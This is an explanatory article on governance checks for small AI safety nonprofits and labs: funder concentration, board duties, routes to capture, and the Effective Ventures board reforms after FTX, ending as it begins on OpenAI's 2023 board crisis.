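# Governance checks for small AI safety nonprofits and labs

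## Why small AI safety groups are hard to check from inside

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over it. Nonprofits and small research labs do much of this work, and most of them have between a handful and a few dozen staff. Governance checks are arrangements that let someone other than an organisation's leader find out what it is doing and, if necessary, stop it. Every charity has a board, which is one such check. Optional checks include independent directors, rules on conflicts of interest, outside audits, a confidential person to take complaints to, and outside review of strategy.

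These groups are awkward to check. They tend to share a few funders. Their directors, staff and grantmakers often know each other socially, many of them through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Much of AI safety's funding and staff has come from EA. Many of the people involved also think their work bears on whether humanity survives the next few decades.

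The movement has tried to examine itself. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of EA's largest donors, collapsed in late 2022. Afterwards, in *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023) reported on roughly two person-months of work on possible reforms, including interviews with about 20 people in six countries. They found few clear wins. Many ideas had thoughtful supporters, but other people thought the same changes might do net harm. They wanted more capacity to investigate organisations or individuals "where something shady might be happening". Wise worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, and Donald at Open Philanthropy, its main funder. Their jobs give some idea of how few people in these circles are independent of the movement, though they are no reason to doubt the report.

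### The groups and their money

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a sense of the scale of an established research nonprofit. Forethought studies how to handle a transition to superintelligent AI. Its baseline budget for 2026 was $4.1 million for 12.93 full-time staff, or about $317,000 per person, and it had enough money to last until mid-December 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works on worst-case outcomes from AI, asks donors for $400,000 in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) to complete the year's target budget.

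Advocacy groups run on similar amounts. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) lists requests of $250,000 to $1 million from ControlAI, which lobbies parliamentarians, and $300,000 to $1.49 million from the campaign group Evitable. Some are very new. In January 2026, Vael Gates founded HIC (2026), which campaigns for an international agreement against building uncontrollable AI. By August, HIC had its second executive director. It combines a 501(c)(3), the ordinary American charity, with a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that can fund work around political candidates that is legally off limits to the charity.

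Evaluators are organisations that test AI models or review AI companies' safety claims. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the most ambitious recent assessment, which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Small labs do technical research but do not build frontier models. "Small" is a loose term for some of them. FAR.AI, for example, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 alone (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). A lab can also outgrow its governance quickly. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) recounts how the interpretability lab Timaeus started on $143,000 in August 2023 and within three years had merged into Resolution, a new organisation with a $160 million grant. Projects too young to have their own charity often operate under a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that supplies their legal status,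 accounts and oversight. The sponsor's board is legally responsible for such a project but may hardly know its staff.

Most of the money comes from a few hands. The largest belong to Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and that spends mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) sets out the main philanthropic funders as of 1 November 2026:

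| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32M | about $138M |

In these figures, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the listed giving in 2025 and 54% in 2026. The numbers are rough because many are Manifund's best guesses and some money appears in two rows. I expect better data to show the same direction, but the fall overstates how much funding has diversified. The biggest newcomer, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without it, Coefficient's share for 2026 is 62%. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended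 in its main 2026 round, and he is one of the funders of Lightcone Commons, a new grant round among the seven smaller entries. A group that lists three funders on its website may therefore be getting some of its money from Moskovitz through all three.

The largest funder is also spending less time on each grant. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its primary investigator, and one grant of $10 million went through 12 days after the first conversation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for the same organisation, tells applicants that they would probably move more than $30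 million in their first year. There are decent reasons for the speed if powerful AI is as close as the grantmakers think, but a board that relies on the funder's scrutiny is now relying on a quicker review. Depending on one funder is also a financial risk. After FTX failed, some recipients in The Seattle Times' *How the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s crypto empire has disrupted AI* no longer knew whether they could spend its founder's money.

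### What a board must do, and what it may skip

A charity's board is legally responsible for checking its leader. Board members are called directors in the United States and trustees in Britain. They appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, approve the budget, and are responsible for the charity's money and purpose. Most boards meet a few times a year and work from papers that the staff prepare.

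Directors of an American nonprofit owe it a duty of care, which means informing themselves and paying the attention a sensible person would, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests before their own. Lawyers often add a duty of obedience to the charity's stated purpose. Most of these rules come from state law, and the state attorney general enforces them. The rules can be weak; Delaware, for example, allows a board with only one director. California is stricter. If a charity incorporates there, people it pays for work other than serving on the board, together with their relatives, may hold no more than 49% of the seats.

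Federal tax law forbids insiders to take a charity's income for themselves and lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tax an executive who takes excessive pay. The IRS also asks larger charities to report on Form 990, their public return, how many of their directors are independent and whether they have written policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing. Federal tax law doesn't require independent directors or either policy, so a charity can report having none of them without breaking that law.

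The United Kingdom has separate charity regulators for England and Wales, Scotland, and Northern Ireland. In England and Wales, trustees must pursue the charity's purposes for the public benefit, follow its governing document, act in its best interests, manage its resources responsibly, use reasonable care and skill, and account for what they do. They are normally unpaid, because a charity needs specific authority to pay someone for being a trustee. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities there, recommends at least three trustees. Its guidance on conflicts of interest is broader than most American rules because it covers loyalty to another person or organisation as well as money. The Charity Governance Code, the sector's main statement of good board practice, is voluntary.

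Here, a conflict of interest is a personal, financial or second-employer interest that could sway a decision someone makes for the organisation. The usual remedy is recusal, which means leaving both the discussion and the vote. American law mostly calls for a director to disclose a financial interest and for the other directors to approve the deal, while recusal tends to depend on the group's own policy. Strictly, an independent board member has no job, funding, family or close social tie to the group's leaders or main funder. The IRS test on Form 990 covers only pay, business dealings and family, so the chief executive's best friend or an employee of the main funder can pass it.

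A small group can legally have a board made up of friends, with no fixed terms and no meetings without the chief executive present. It can also have nobody outside management to hear complaints and no outsider who has ever read its strategy. The law requires a full audit only above a certain size, which varies by country and state.

### Three routes to capture

The example organisation is invented. It has 12 staff, four directors, a budget of $2.5 million a year, and one grantmaker that supplies 80% of its income. Without that grantmaker, the remaining $500,000 would keep it running for about ten weeks. It spends roughly $208,000 per member of staff, well below Forethought's figure, so most real groups of its size should be able to afford any check that it can.

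Capture happens when a body meant to judge independently comes to serve those it depends on for money, access, jobs or friendship. It can happen without a bribe, and often without anyone asking for it.

Money can discourage a board from investigating its own group. For example, a board might learn, six weeks before a large grant comes up for renewal, that the group's best-known result rests on mishandled data. Two directors want an outside investigation, but the chief executive truthfully points out that the grantmaker would hear about it and that without the renewal everyone would lose their job by spring. The board decides to look into the matter after the renewal. Nobody at the grantmaker asked for the delay, and the programme officer would probably be appalled by it.

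A dominant funder seems to be the best check a small group has against theft or incompetence, because it has good reason to want its money spent honestly and can force out a bad leader by threatening to withdraw it. It is a much weaker check on mistakes it shares, such as a research agenda that its own staff championed, and it doesn't help an employee whose complaint is about the funder.

An AI company can capture a safety group without funding it. Suppose the example organisation tests an unreleased model and finds in its draft report that one of the company's safety claims is false. The company's safety lead asks for gentler wording and mentions that the next model is a month away and that the company hasn't finalised its list of outside testers. The lead tester has applied for a job at the company without telling anyone. The organisation changes "the claim is false" to "we could not confirm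 the claim" before publishing the report.

Better access makes an evaluator more useful but also gives it more to lose, and real evaluators cannot avoid this tradeoff. METR says the depth of its access to the four companies' models and private information let it state a bound on risk without the caveats its earlier work needed. Barnes writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that labs give METR free model access for evaluations, and that several also give it free access for other research.

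Jobs and donations also tie the AI safety field to Anthropic, a company its evaluators are supposed to judge. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for one EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity at $112 billion, based on the price of the company's stock market debut. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If much of that money reaches AI safety, the field will have more funders, but many of them will have fortunes that depend on Anthropic.

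Internal checks can also fail because directors and staff are friends and share an outlook. Suppose a junior researcher at the example organisation reports that the operations manager has been sending contracts to his girlfriend's firm. Three of the four directors have known him since they were in a student EA group together, and one used to share a house with him. They ring him, hear a reasonable explanation, and close the matter that evening. When the fourth director, an accountant from outside the field, asks to see the invoices, the others kindly tell her that she lacks context.

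Such overlaps also exist in the real field. Transformer notes that Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and is married to one of Anthropic's founders. The same article discloses that Transformer's own primary funder is Coefficient Giving. In Manifund's listing, the head of one fund evaluates applications for another, and FAR.AI, a grantee of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, sits on a panel that gives non-binding advice on that fund's proposed grants. None of this is improper in itself, since in a field this small, people with no ties often know little about the work. Removing the friendships would not remove the problem, because four strangers who all expect transformative AI within three years would probably approve the same strategy without much argument.

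That shared expectation can dull people's judgement and, worse, make ordinary rules seem less important than the mission. This is a risk in a high-conviction group, an organisation whose members share a strong belief that its mission bears on a catastrophe. Suppose a manager believes that her project cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 lives in expectation, even without counting future generations, and a misleading grant report or an unfair dismissal seems trivial by comparison. Her arithmetic is correct, but she supplied the one-in-a-million figure herself, has a stake in the answer, and left out the harm to a field that asks for public trust when people find out. Like-minded colleagues are badly placed to catch this because they accept the premise and argue about the size of the benefit. They also believe that a scandal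 would damage work on which lives depend, which gives them a respectable reason to keep quiet. Conviction can also lead people to be more careful, as in airlines and operating theatres, which use many checks because lives are at stake. But someone has to treat the checks as part of the mission before a difficult case arises.

### Five questions for any check

Different checks catch different failures. In a funder-independent audit, neither the audited group nor its main funder chooses, pays or can remove the auditor. Such an audit might well turn up the girlfriend's invoices, but it wouldn't assess whether the research agenda makes sense. The group would need a strategy review for that, in which outsiders assess whether its plan and the beliefs behind it are sound. An ombudsperson is a confidential and impartial person outside the chain of command to whom anyone can bring a concern. They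 may hear about bullying that no accountant would find, but only if somebody reports it.

Different people or organizations may hold the powers to appoint, pay and dismiss a checker, so it's worth asking who holds each one. A grantmaker that pays an investigator but cannot fire her has much less influence over her than one that can do both. A chief executive who picks the directors has a good deal of influence over them even if none of them takes a salary.

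If each of the example organisation's directors gives two hours a month, the board has 96 hours a year to oversee about 20,000 hours of staff work. Nearly everything the board learns will come through the chief executive, unless directors can also read the accounts themselves and talk to junior staff privately.

Ignoring a finding sometimes has no consequences, particularly where the report goes only to the person it criticises. A checker has more influence if she can publish her findings, if a grant payment is held until the group answers, or if the board has committed in advance to replying in writing. A director can also apply pressure by resigning, but only once.

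Governance checks take money, staff time and scarce people. One percent of the example organisation's budget is $25,000, which pays for about six weeks of one employee's time. For many checks, finding the money will be easier than finding a person who understands AI safety, has no tie to the group or its funder, and wants the job. If a dozen groups recruit the same few people, those people will soon be colleagues of each other and of everyone they are supposed to check.

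## Effective Ventures: replacing a board tied to its funder

Effective Ventures (EV) is a pair of linked charities, one British and one American, that acted as fiscal sponsor to much of the effective altruism movement. It began in 2011 to house two small projects, 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. By November 2022 it housed about a dozen, including the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Forethought, the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy and Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford. Each project had its own director, but all were legally part of EV, and the trustees of the two charities were responsible for everything they did.

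The trustees also did much of the managing. Neither charity had a chief executive before FTX collapsed, so the boards made decisions that a chief executive would normally make, which left them supervising their own work. They had little staff support. EV UK's first in-house lawyer for all these projects started in July 2022, and it had no dedicated finance team until that year, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024).

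### Two trustees at the FTX Foundation

One EV trustee, Nick Beckstead, was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, a nonprofit that FTX funded. Another, the philosopher William MacAskill, was an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaking fund the foundation had created. EV took money from the foundation, so both trustees had roles with the donor and the recipient.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Eight days later EV UK reported a serious incident to the Charity Commission and disclosed that it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. By 2 December the other trustees had excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from every discussion and decision about the bankruptcy. They ringfenced the money and obtained a defence against money laundering from the National Crime Agency, which protects an organisation that has to handle funds it suspects are criminal. EV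 UK later took independent legal advice, settled with the FTX estate and returned about $4.2 million.

Some of the damage predated the bankruptcy. During 2022 a few EV projects spent grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were actually spending general funds that nobody had allotted to them. Excluding the two trustees in December could not undo that. Recusal is more useful earlier, when a board is deciding whether to accept a donor's money and how heavily to rely on it.

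### Both halves of the Commission's finding

The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December 2022 and published its report on 22 May 2024. It examined whether the charity's assets were safe and how the trustees had handled their relationships with funders, and used its legal powers several times to obtain documents from the trustees and third parties.

The Charity Commission found that EV UK had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest. The governing document explained how to manage a conflict, but nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise one or told them how to raise it. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. The Commission thought the two trustees' outside roles had made it unclear whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation at any given time. It also found that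 EV UK had financial policies but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew.

The Commission found no evidence, however, that any conflict over the FTX Foundation's money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. It concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. Effective Ventures (2024) announced that day that the inquiry had found no wrongdoing. Its statement quoted the sentence about unmanaged conflicts but did not mention the missing process.

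These findings are compatible, since a charity can lack a procedure for years and never need it. But a charity that doesn't ask its trustees to declare conflicts will have few records of them, so the absence of evidence is a little less reassuring than it would be at a charity with a full register. Still, the Commission had 17 months to investigate and could compel people to hand over documents.

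A better process would almost certainly not have exposed the fraud. The other trustees didn't need a disclosure form to know that Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation, and a law firm that EV hired found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the crime. EV has since started checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, but the screening service relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misbehaviour, so FTX's founder would probably have passed in 2021.

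Declaring a conflict at least makes someone else responsible for asking the questions that the conflicted trustee would find awkward, such as how many salaries depend on money that FTX hasn't sent yet.

### A new board with ties to a different funder

EV first appointed interim chief executives, at EV UK in November 2022 and at EV US in January 2023. The EV US appointee, Zach Robinson, had been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. In December 2022 EV UK also stopped being the sole member of EV US, a position with roughly the powers of a company's only shareholder. In early 2023 EV UK adopted a scheme of delegation, which sets out which decisions the board keeps and which it leaves to managers and project leads.

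Changing the trustees took longer. In April 2023 Effective Ventures announced that Rebecca Kagan had resigned from the American board because she disagreed with the strategy and approach of both boards in the preceding months. Robinson joined it, as did Eli Rose, who worked at Open Philanthropy. The other two members were Beckstead and Nicole Ross, who led CEA's Community Health team. Five months after FTX failed, the four people overseeing EV US could hardly be called outsiders: they were its chief executive, one of its employees, an employee of its main funder and the former head of FTX's foundation.

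The remaining trustees from before the collapse left over the following year. Effective Ventures' *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* announced in February 2024 that Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel were leaving the British board and Ross the American one. All three had wanted to leave earlier but stayed partly because EV was still looking for replacements. Rose moved to the British board, and Anna Weldon, Open Philanthropy's director of internal operations, joined the American one. In March, the British board added Patrick Gruban, a co-director of EA Germany who had criticised EV's boards the year before, as Effective Ventures' *Patrick Gruban has joined the EV UK board* reported. In one of the easiest governance reforms of this period, Gruban published his email address and asked people to write to him about anything the board ought to know.

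The Charity Commission's public register entry, *Trustees Effective Ventures Foundation*, then listed three trustees: Gruban, Rose and Lincoln Quirk, who had founded the money-transfer company Sendwave. All three had joined after the collapse, and neither board had any members left from before it.

EV also changed how it chose people. It gave more weight to operational experience, where it had previously looked for familiarity with EA and with fields such as philosophy, and it made integrity an explicit criterion. A candidate went through the following steps:

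1. interviews with current board members;
2. a declaration of interests, with prompts to help the candidate spot conflicts;
3. a written exercise on controversies that might come up about the candidate;
4. a consultation with CEA's Community Health team;
5. a period in which the heads of EV's projects could object to finalists;
6. a character reference from someone the candidate named;
7. references that EV sought itself from people who had worked with the candidate;
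8. a review of the candidate's social media.

This process is more thorough than what most small nonprofits do, and steps 6 and 7 make it hard to hide a bad working relationship. But the sitting board, the Community Health team and the project heads all belonged to EV. A process like this is good at finding people whom insiders trust, and gives no particular advantage to candidates they don't know. The objection period also let the people whom a trustee would oversee complain about the appointment in advance.

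The new rules on conflicts are simpler and easier to copy. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), new trustees read the policy, sign a declaration of interests and receive training. The declaration covers investments, gifts, hospitality and close relationships with people at EV or related organisations. The charity's legal team keeps a register, which trustees must update when something changes. Every board meeting opens with a request to disclose relevant conflicts, and every written resolution requires the same disclosure.

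EV's trustees began to recuse themselves often, sometimes when the policy did not require it. On a board of three, one recusal leaves two people to decide, with nobody to break the tie if they disagree.

Recusal also works badly for the largest conflict a board like this can have, which is a trustee working for the charity's main funder. Open Philanthropy supplied most of EV UK's funding. A trustee who works for such a funder can leave the room when the board discusses a particular grant application, but the budget, the chief executive's pay and the plan for next year all depend on the same money. If the trustee leaves for all of those discussions, the charity gains very little from the appointment. EV had removed its trustees' ties to FTX but kept, or added, ties to the funder it depended on most. Open Philanthropy was a far better funder to be tied to, but a complaint about it would have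 met much the same difficulty as a complaint about FTX in 2022.

### How far the wind-down has gone

In November 2023, after a year of reforms, the trustees decided to make every project an independent organisation and to sponsor no new ones. Most projects wanted to leave, and the trustees wanted each project to have its own board and to be protected from legal and reputational trouble in the others. Zach Robinson wrote in *EV updates* that he expected the process to take one to two years.

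| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | Independent from 31 August 2024 |
| GovAI | Independent from 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | Independent from 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | Independent from 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial (fellowships for teenagers) | Independent from 11 April 2025 |
| EA Funds (grantmaking) | Merged into CEA on 1 July 2025 |
| Wytham Abbey | Closed; building sold in November 2025 |
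| CEA | Last project left inside EV in early 2026 |

CEA has been the slowest project to leave. Zach Robinson and Oscar Howie (2026), in *Building sustainable momentum*, wrote that its departure had taken longer than planned and that they were now aiming for early to mid-2026. In August 2026 the American charity's donation page, *Effective Ventures Foundation USA Inc*, directed CEA's supporters to a separate page for a new CEA charity, but still described the spin-out as under way. That month Effective Ventures' website still described EV UK as a registered charity with a board. Nearly three years after the decision, almost all the operating projects have left, but the organisation that housed them seems to remain. EV UK gave no firmer date for winding down than "in 2026 or beyond".

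Independence was expensive for the larger projects. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism Spinout Costs* (2024) records a grant of $460,000 to EV UK towards CEA's departure, and Open Philanthropy gave EV US another $990,000 for the same purpose. The main funder therefore paid $1.45 million to separate one organisation from its sponsor. CEA's operations team also grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025, partly by taking over staff from EV. But CEA's new structure needs only one chief executive, while EV's required two.

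The break-up also increased the need for directors. EV's two boards had seven members between them in 2024. If ten projects each want a board of five, they must fill fifty seats, mostly from the same circle. 80,000 Hours announced seven people across the two boards it set up on leaving. One worked at Open Philanthropy and had previously been a manager at 80,000 Hours. Others were the general counsel of EV, the chief operating officer of Longview, a former chief executive of METR, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute and a deputy director at the UK's AI Security Institute. The seventh, Anna Weldon, joined both boards. She had previously sat on the EV board that oversaw CEA, and had by then moved from Open Philanthropy to become CEA's chief operating officer.

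These are capable people, and several know a great deal about running organisations. 80,000 Hours has also gained directors who can give it more attention than EV's trustees could. But Weldon had held roles at the funder, the overseer and the organisation being overseen within about two years, so a junior employee with a grievance might understandably wonder whether anyone independent would hear it.

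### What a fiscal sponsor can and cannot do for a tiny group

A project with two or three staff may have no practical way to recruit a good board, but it can join a fiscal sponsor instead. Donors then give to the sponsor, which holds the project's money, runs its payroll and signs its contracts. Because the sponsor controls the bank account, the project's leader cannot pay herself or a friend's company without approval from someone who works for a different organisation.

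Sponsors also spread the cost of compliance over many projects. If a sponsor charges a percentage of income, a project with a budget of $300,000 a year pays $3,000 for each percentage point. The project should compare the whole fee with what it would otherwise spend on bookkeeping, insurance, legal advice and its own time. A low fee may mean that nobody is examining the payments.

EV's history shows two weaknesses in the arrangement. The first is that trustees had too little time for each project. A trustee who gave EV ten hours a month would have had less than an hour for each of a dozen projects, even if the umbrella organization itself had needed none. EV's trustees put in more time than most charity trustees do, but each project still got less oversight than an ordinary board would have given it. Julia Wise, who wrote the advice for boards that came out of the 2023 reform project, asks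 who has the authority to dismiss a project head who is doing badly, and any sponsored group should be able to answer that.

Shared liability is the more dangerous weakness. Projects that had never taken money from FTX were legally part of a charity that had, so they shared its lawyers, regulator and publicity. In the first weeks, staff of every EV project needed central approval to publish anything about FTX, because a careless remark by one project could have harmed all of them in court. CEA might have wanted to explain itself to the movement, for example, but a research project with no interest in the subject would have shared the legal risk.

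The sponsor's own reserves matter too. At 30 June 2024, EV UK had £43.3 million in total funds, but its free reserves (unrestricted money neither set aside for a purpose nor tied up in fixed assets) were negative £1.3 million. To meet a large claim, it would have had to use money set aside for other purposes or sell a building. EV UK had trouble selling Wytham Abbey, which it bought in 2022. It first tried to resell the property at the price it had paid, wrote its value down by £8.6 million and finally sold it for £6 million. The write-down caused most of the fall in EV UK's unrestricted funds from £15.4 million to £6.1 million in a year.

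Fiscal sponsorship can still be a reasonable choice for a group of two or three people, but the group should probably pick a sponsor whose other projects have different donors and risks. A sponsor with no connection to AI safety may be better still, because the people approving payments would have no obligations to the group's friends. They couldn't judge its research, but they could still check its invoices. Before signing, the group should ask to see the sponsor's free reserves, find out what happens to its money if somebody sues another project, and get the terms for leaving in writing.

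### Advice from the 2023 reform project

Wise's advice, some of it fairly specific, draws on conversations with board members inside and outside EA and with staff who deal with boards.

Wise suggests that directors give at least two hours a month once an organisation has about five full-time staff, and much more during a crisis. Directors should have fixed terms that the board can renew. Without a fixed term, a director who has lost interest tends to stay because asking her to leave would be rude, whereas the end of a term automatically prompts the board to consider whether she should continue. Boards need a way to hold some discussions without staff present. They should also hear from junior employees directly, for example by holding office hours or attending staff events, because junior employees see things that senior staff don't report.

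Wise weakly recommends against having employees as voting board members, except for the executive director. An employee on the board reports to the executive director, who reports to the board. EV US had this arrangement when Ross was both a trustee and an employee.

Holding several roles in the movement causes other problems. People hesitate to criticise someone who sits on one board, advises a funder and works at a third organisation, because they might want a job or a grant from any of them. A scandal at one organisation spreads to the others, or forces the person to recuse themselves just when a board is short of members, as happened with Beckstead and MacAskill. The person also has to keep track of what each organisation has told them in confidence.

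Wise sees both drawbacks and benefits to having funders on boards. Outside EA, funders commonly take board seats, and Ford Foundation staff often sit on the boards of its grantees. A funder's presence can make other directors less frank because they don't want to look bad in front of the person who renews the grant. It can also help the grantee, since a director can see legally privileged information that the organisation could not otherwise show to a funder. If a funder has a seat, the other directors may want a private channel or occasional meetings without the funder.

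But Wise thinks reliance on a single funder is a more significant risk than a funder's board seat. Open Philanthropy's money already gave it power similar to a board's, whether or not its staff held seats. She gives EV US and EV UK as examples where current or former Open Philanthropy staff also made up a large part of the board. Her employer, CEA, was still part of EV when she wrote this, so she was describing the people who oversaw it.

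She seems right about the relative size of the two risks. Even if its employee left the example organisation's board, the grantmaker could still close the organisation in ten weeks. But the board can act on the smaller risk much sooner. Finding enough new donors to reduce one funder's share from 80% to 40% could take years and may be impossible, while a funder's employee can move from a voting seat to an observer seat at the next meeting. The funder could still observe the organisation, and the other directors could ask the observer to leave when they discussed the grant.

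### Do outside directors know enough to be useful?

Groups like these often say outsiders would not understand the work or care enough about it. EV's experience offers some support for both worries.

Few people were willing to serve. A reader commenting on EV's February 2024 announcement asked whether few candidates had met the criteria or many had said no. Either is plausible. For many months after the collapse, the boards met for an hour twice a week, on top of members' other work. Candidates would be joining a charity that was under investigation, and they could not read its legally privileged papers before accepting. In Britain, the charity could hardly pay them. Wise heard from other organisations that they too wanted directors from beyond the usual names, but that people with fewer ties to the movement were less willing to give the time.

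Familiarity with the effective altruism movement is also useful. EV had to decide whether Wytham Abbey was worth keeping, how a statement about FTX would affect a dozen different projects, and whether those projects could survive alone. An outsider would have needed weeks of explanation. One person who had pressed EV to hire more experts from outside EA later listed all the major problems he knew it had run into and checked whether outsiders had handled them better. To his dismay, insiders had outperformed outside experts about as often as the reverse. A second person who tried the same exercise also found mixed results. Both lists were private, compiled from memory, and mostly about staff and contractors, and experts who arrive in the middle of a crisis inherit other people's decisions. The results are still a reason not to assume that professional experience always leads to better performance.

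Spotting the failures that the Charity Commission described, though, required no knowledge of EA. EV UK did not ask incoming trustees about their conflicts of interest or follow its own financial policies. Its projects spent grants before the money arrived, and nobody was in charge day to day. Any competent charity accountant would have objected to each of these within her first few meetings. The trustees were committed and gave EV a great deal of their time, but they may have been too busy with decisions that did require knowledge of EA to notice these problems.

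So a small group can reasonably want both kinds of director and divide the work between them. Insiders can better judge whether a research agenda is promising. Outsiders should chair discussions of accounts, conflicts of interest, executive pay and complaints, where friendship does the most damage and specialist knowledge helps least. An outsider who is there only to make the board look respectable, and who always defers because she feels she lacks context, contributes very little.

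One independent trustee on a board of four can ask for the invoices and be outvoted three to one. Two can support each other and, where a tied motion fails, block a decision. If one of the two insiders has a conflict of interest and leaves the room, the independent trustees become the majority. EV never had a board like this before the collapse, so its history gives no direct evidence that two independent trustees would have prevented anything, and the case for them rests on the kind of mistakes EV made.

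### Two outside directors for the example organisation

Replacing two of the example organisation's four directors with outsiders as their terms end would be cheaper than adding two seats, and would give outsiders half the votes. The staff time this takes can be priced at about $125 an hour, which is the organisation's budget divided by its total staff hours.

Wise collected estimates from organisations with about 40 staff. One estimated that coordinating its board took 20 hours of staff time a month, and another estimated about 6. Moving directors on and off the board took about 10 hours, and governance paperwork, including conflict declarations, took 3 hours a year. The example organisation already prepares papers for four directors, so it should count only the extra work. The table uses assumed figures of 60 hours to find and vet two people, and 4 hours a month to explain things to them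 that an insider would already know.

| Item | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Search and vetting, 60 staff hours | $7,500 | none |
| Handover and induction, 10 staff hours | $1,250 | none |
| Conflict paperwork, 3 staff hours | $375 | $375 |
| Extra briefing, 48 staff hours | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Directors' pay, 48 hours at $125 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $21,125 | $12,375 |

Without pay, the totals are $15,125 and $6,375. Either way, the first year costs less than 1% of the budget, and one outside director would cost a little over half as much as two. The search is the least certain item. If it took three times as long, the first year would cost about $36,000 with pay. The organisation would also have to repeat some of the search whenever a director left.

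Paying nonprofit directors is lawful in the United States but unusual. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the EA movement, started paying its directors, hoping this would let busy people give more time. Trustees in England and Wales are normally unpaid, so a group there should plan for an unpaid board. A fee of $3,000 a year per director is too small to buy a professional's silence. A much larger fee would give directors another reason not to annoy the people who reappoint them.

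The table leaves out insurance. Wise recommends that every board have directors' and officers' cover, which pays when someone sues board members personally over their decisions. A group that already has a policy should ask the insurer about the change of directors, and one without a policy should get a quote before it approaches candidates. Outsiders who have personal assets to lose and no attachment to the cause will probably want to see the policy.

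Directors have to give more time in a crisis. EV's boards met for an hour twice a week, which comes to nearly nine hours a month, not counting time spent reading documents. Six months of that would add about 80 hours for the two directors together, or $10,000 at the same hourly rate. Candidates should hear about this possible workload, as well as the usual two hours a month, before they accept.

Wise directs people willing to serve on boards to the EA Good Governance Project, which collects profiles of potential board members. Using it may save the example organisation some of those 60 hours, but it draws on people already in the movement, so the organisation would still need to check candidates for ties to the chief executive and the grantmaker. For the seat that deals with money and complaints, the group would do better to approach retired charity finance directors and employment lawyers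 from outside the EA movement, and to tell them plainly that the job is to question invoices closely.

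## OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust: whether independent overseers can enforce a decision

Two outside directors with half the votes can stop a bad decision, but sometimes a board has to remove the person who runs the organisation, which is harder. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and took him back five days later. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, has given an outside trust the power to choose most of its directors. Both companies are much larger than the example organisation, but they are used here because small labs rarely have this kind of dispute in public.

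OpenAI's directors had almost complete formal power, meaning what the law and an organisation's governing documents let an overseer do. They had far less usable power, meaning what an overseer can do without having to reverse it a week later.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a company under it to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both, and the company's investors had no vote on it. The directors also had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, which is why they could fire a successful chief executive, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. That chief executive, Sam Altman, had helped design the arrangement.

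On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman and removed the chair, Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who was also a trustee of EV UK at the time. Brockman was not on the video call in which they told Altman, and a governance expert quoted in Fortune (2023) expressed surprise that the chair hadn't known.

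The board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with it and that it had lost confidence in him. It gave no examples, and staff learned little more over the following days. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many employees had been about to sell equity at a price that valued OpenAI at over $80 billion. Venture capitalists also pressed for Altman's return. The board gave in, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

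### What the review and the directors said

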